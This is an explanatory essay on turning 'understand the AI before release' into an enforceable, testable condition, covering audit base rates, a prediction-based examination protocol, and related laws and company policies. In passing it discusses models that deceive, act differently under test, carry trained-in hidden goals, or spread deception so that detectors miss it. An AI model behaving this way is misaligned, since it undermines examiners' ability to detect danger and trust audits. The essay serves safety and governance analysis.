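The value of rejecting bad models depends on how often training produces good ones. Suppose an audit never rejects a safe model and catches 90% of dangerous ones. If half of all training runs produce a dangerous model, 100 runs will give 50 safe models and 5 dangerous ones that pass, so about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous. If 99 runs out of 100 produce a dangerous model, 1 safe model and about 10 dangerous ones will pass, so about 91% are dangerous. The audit that was very useful in the first case is nearly worthless in the second. Different estimates of how often training produces safe models may explain much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Soares and people who put more hope in interpretability.

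### Making the condition checkable

The rule "Nobody may release an AI that people don't understand" is too vague to enforce because it doesn't specify who must understand the system, which of its operations they must understand, or how well.

If only the developer has to understand an AI system, everyone else must take the developer's word for it. Outside examiners would be more trustworthy, but they would need access to the weights. A computer program's understanding of the system should probably not be enough, at least if people can't check the program's answers.

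A rule that required understanding all of a system's operations would currently exclude every large language model. A narrower rule could cover only the operations behind a particular danger, such as those a model uses to distinguish a test from real use. This would be easier to meet, but *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* raises the possibility that deception is spread so widely through a model that no single part is deceptive. For example, examiners looking for a "deception circuit" would find nothing wrong with a model that misled people by combining a general ability to predict what they believe with a general tendency to write what they will approve of.

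How well someone understands a system is the easiest of the three to measure, because understanding should lead to correct predictions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives some examples. If one pattern of activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply. If researchers know why a model deceives someone, they should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops it. In another exercise, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and other groups try to discover it. Amodei describes a similar contest at Anthropic, in which several teams found a flaw planted in a model, some with the help of interpretability tools. The successful teams may not all have needed those tools, so finding a flaw doesn't by itself prove that a team understood the mechanism.

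An examiner could combine these ideas into a check:

1. The developer names a dangerous behaviour and describes the mechanism that controls it.
2. The examiner chooses unfamiliar situations and interventions.
3. The developer predicts what the model will do in each, without running it.
4. A second team, which has seen only the model's past behaviour, makes its own predictions.
5. The examiner runs the model and compares the results.

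The second team matters because a developer might predict well just by knowing how the model usually behaves. If both teams do equally well, the developer's account of the mechanism has not improved its predictions.

Such a check would have its own limits. A developer whose predictions are wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right, and the check would almost certainly miss failures that occur once in a billion uses. Developers would also learn to do well on the check itself. The DeepMind team warns of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss any subtler deception.

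### What laws and companies require

Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early to mandate AI "scans" by law, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. California passed a disclosure law for the largest developers later that year. Amodei also predicted, but did not promise, that scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

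Some existing laws require a kind of understanding. American lenders must be able to give the "specific reasons" for turning down an applicant, and Amodei notes that rules of this sort keep opaque models out of mortgage decisions. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of those systems. This duty does not apply yet.

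The lending rule concerns the reasons for one decision, and the European rule concerns what the system can and can't do. Neither requires an explanation of how the system carries out basic cognitive operations. An overseer could satisfy the European rule by knowing that a hiring program is unreliable for applicants with foreign degrees, without knowing what happens inside it. Philosophers would call the system's abilities, rather than its computation, the target of understanding here.

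Recent proposals to slow AI down also set conditions other than understanding. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next major model by six weeks, until January. It has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Even 90 days is far shorter than the 5 to 10 years that Amodei thought a reliable scan would take. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A developer might be able to meet that requirement by restricting what a model can access, without explaining how the model works.
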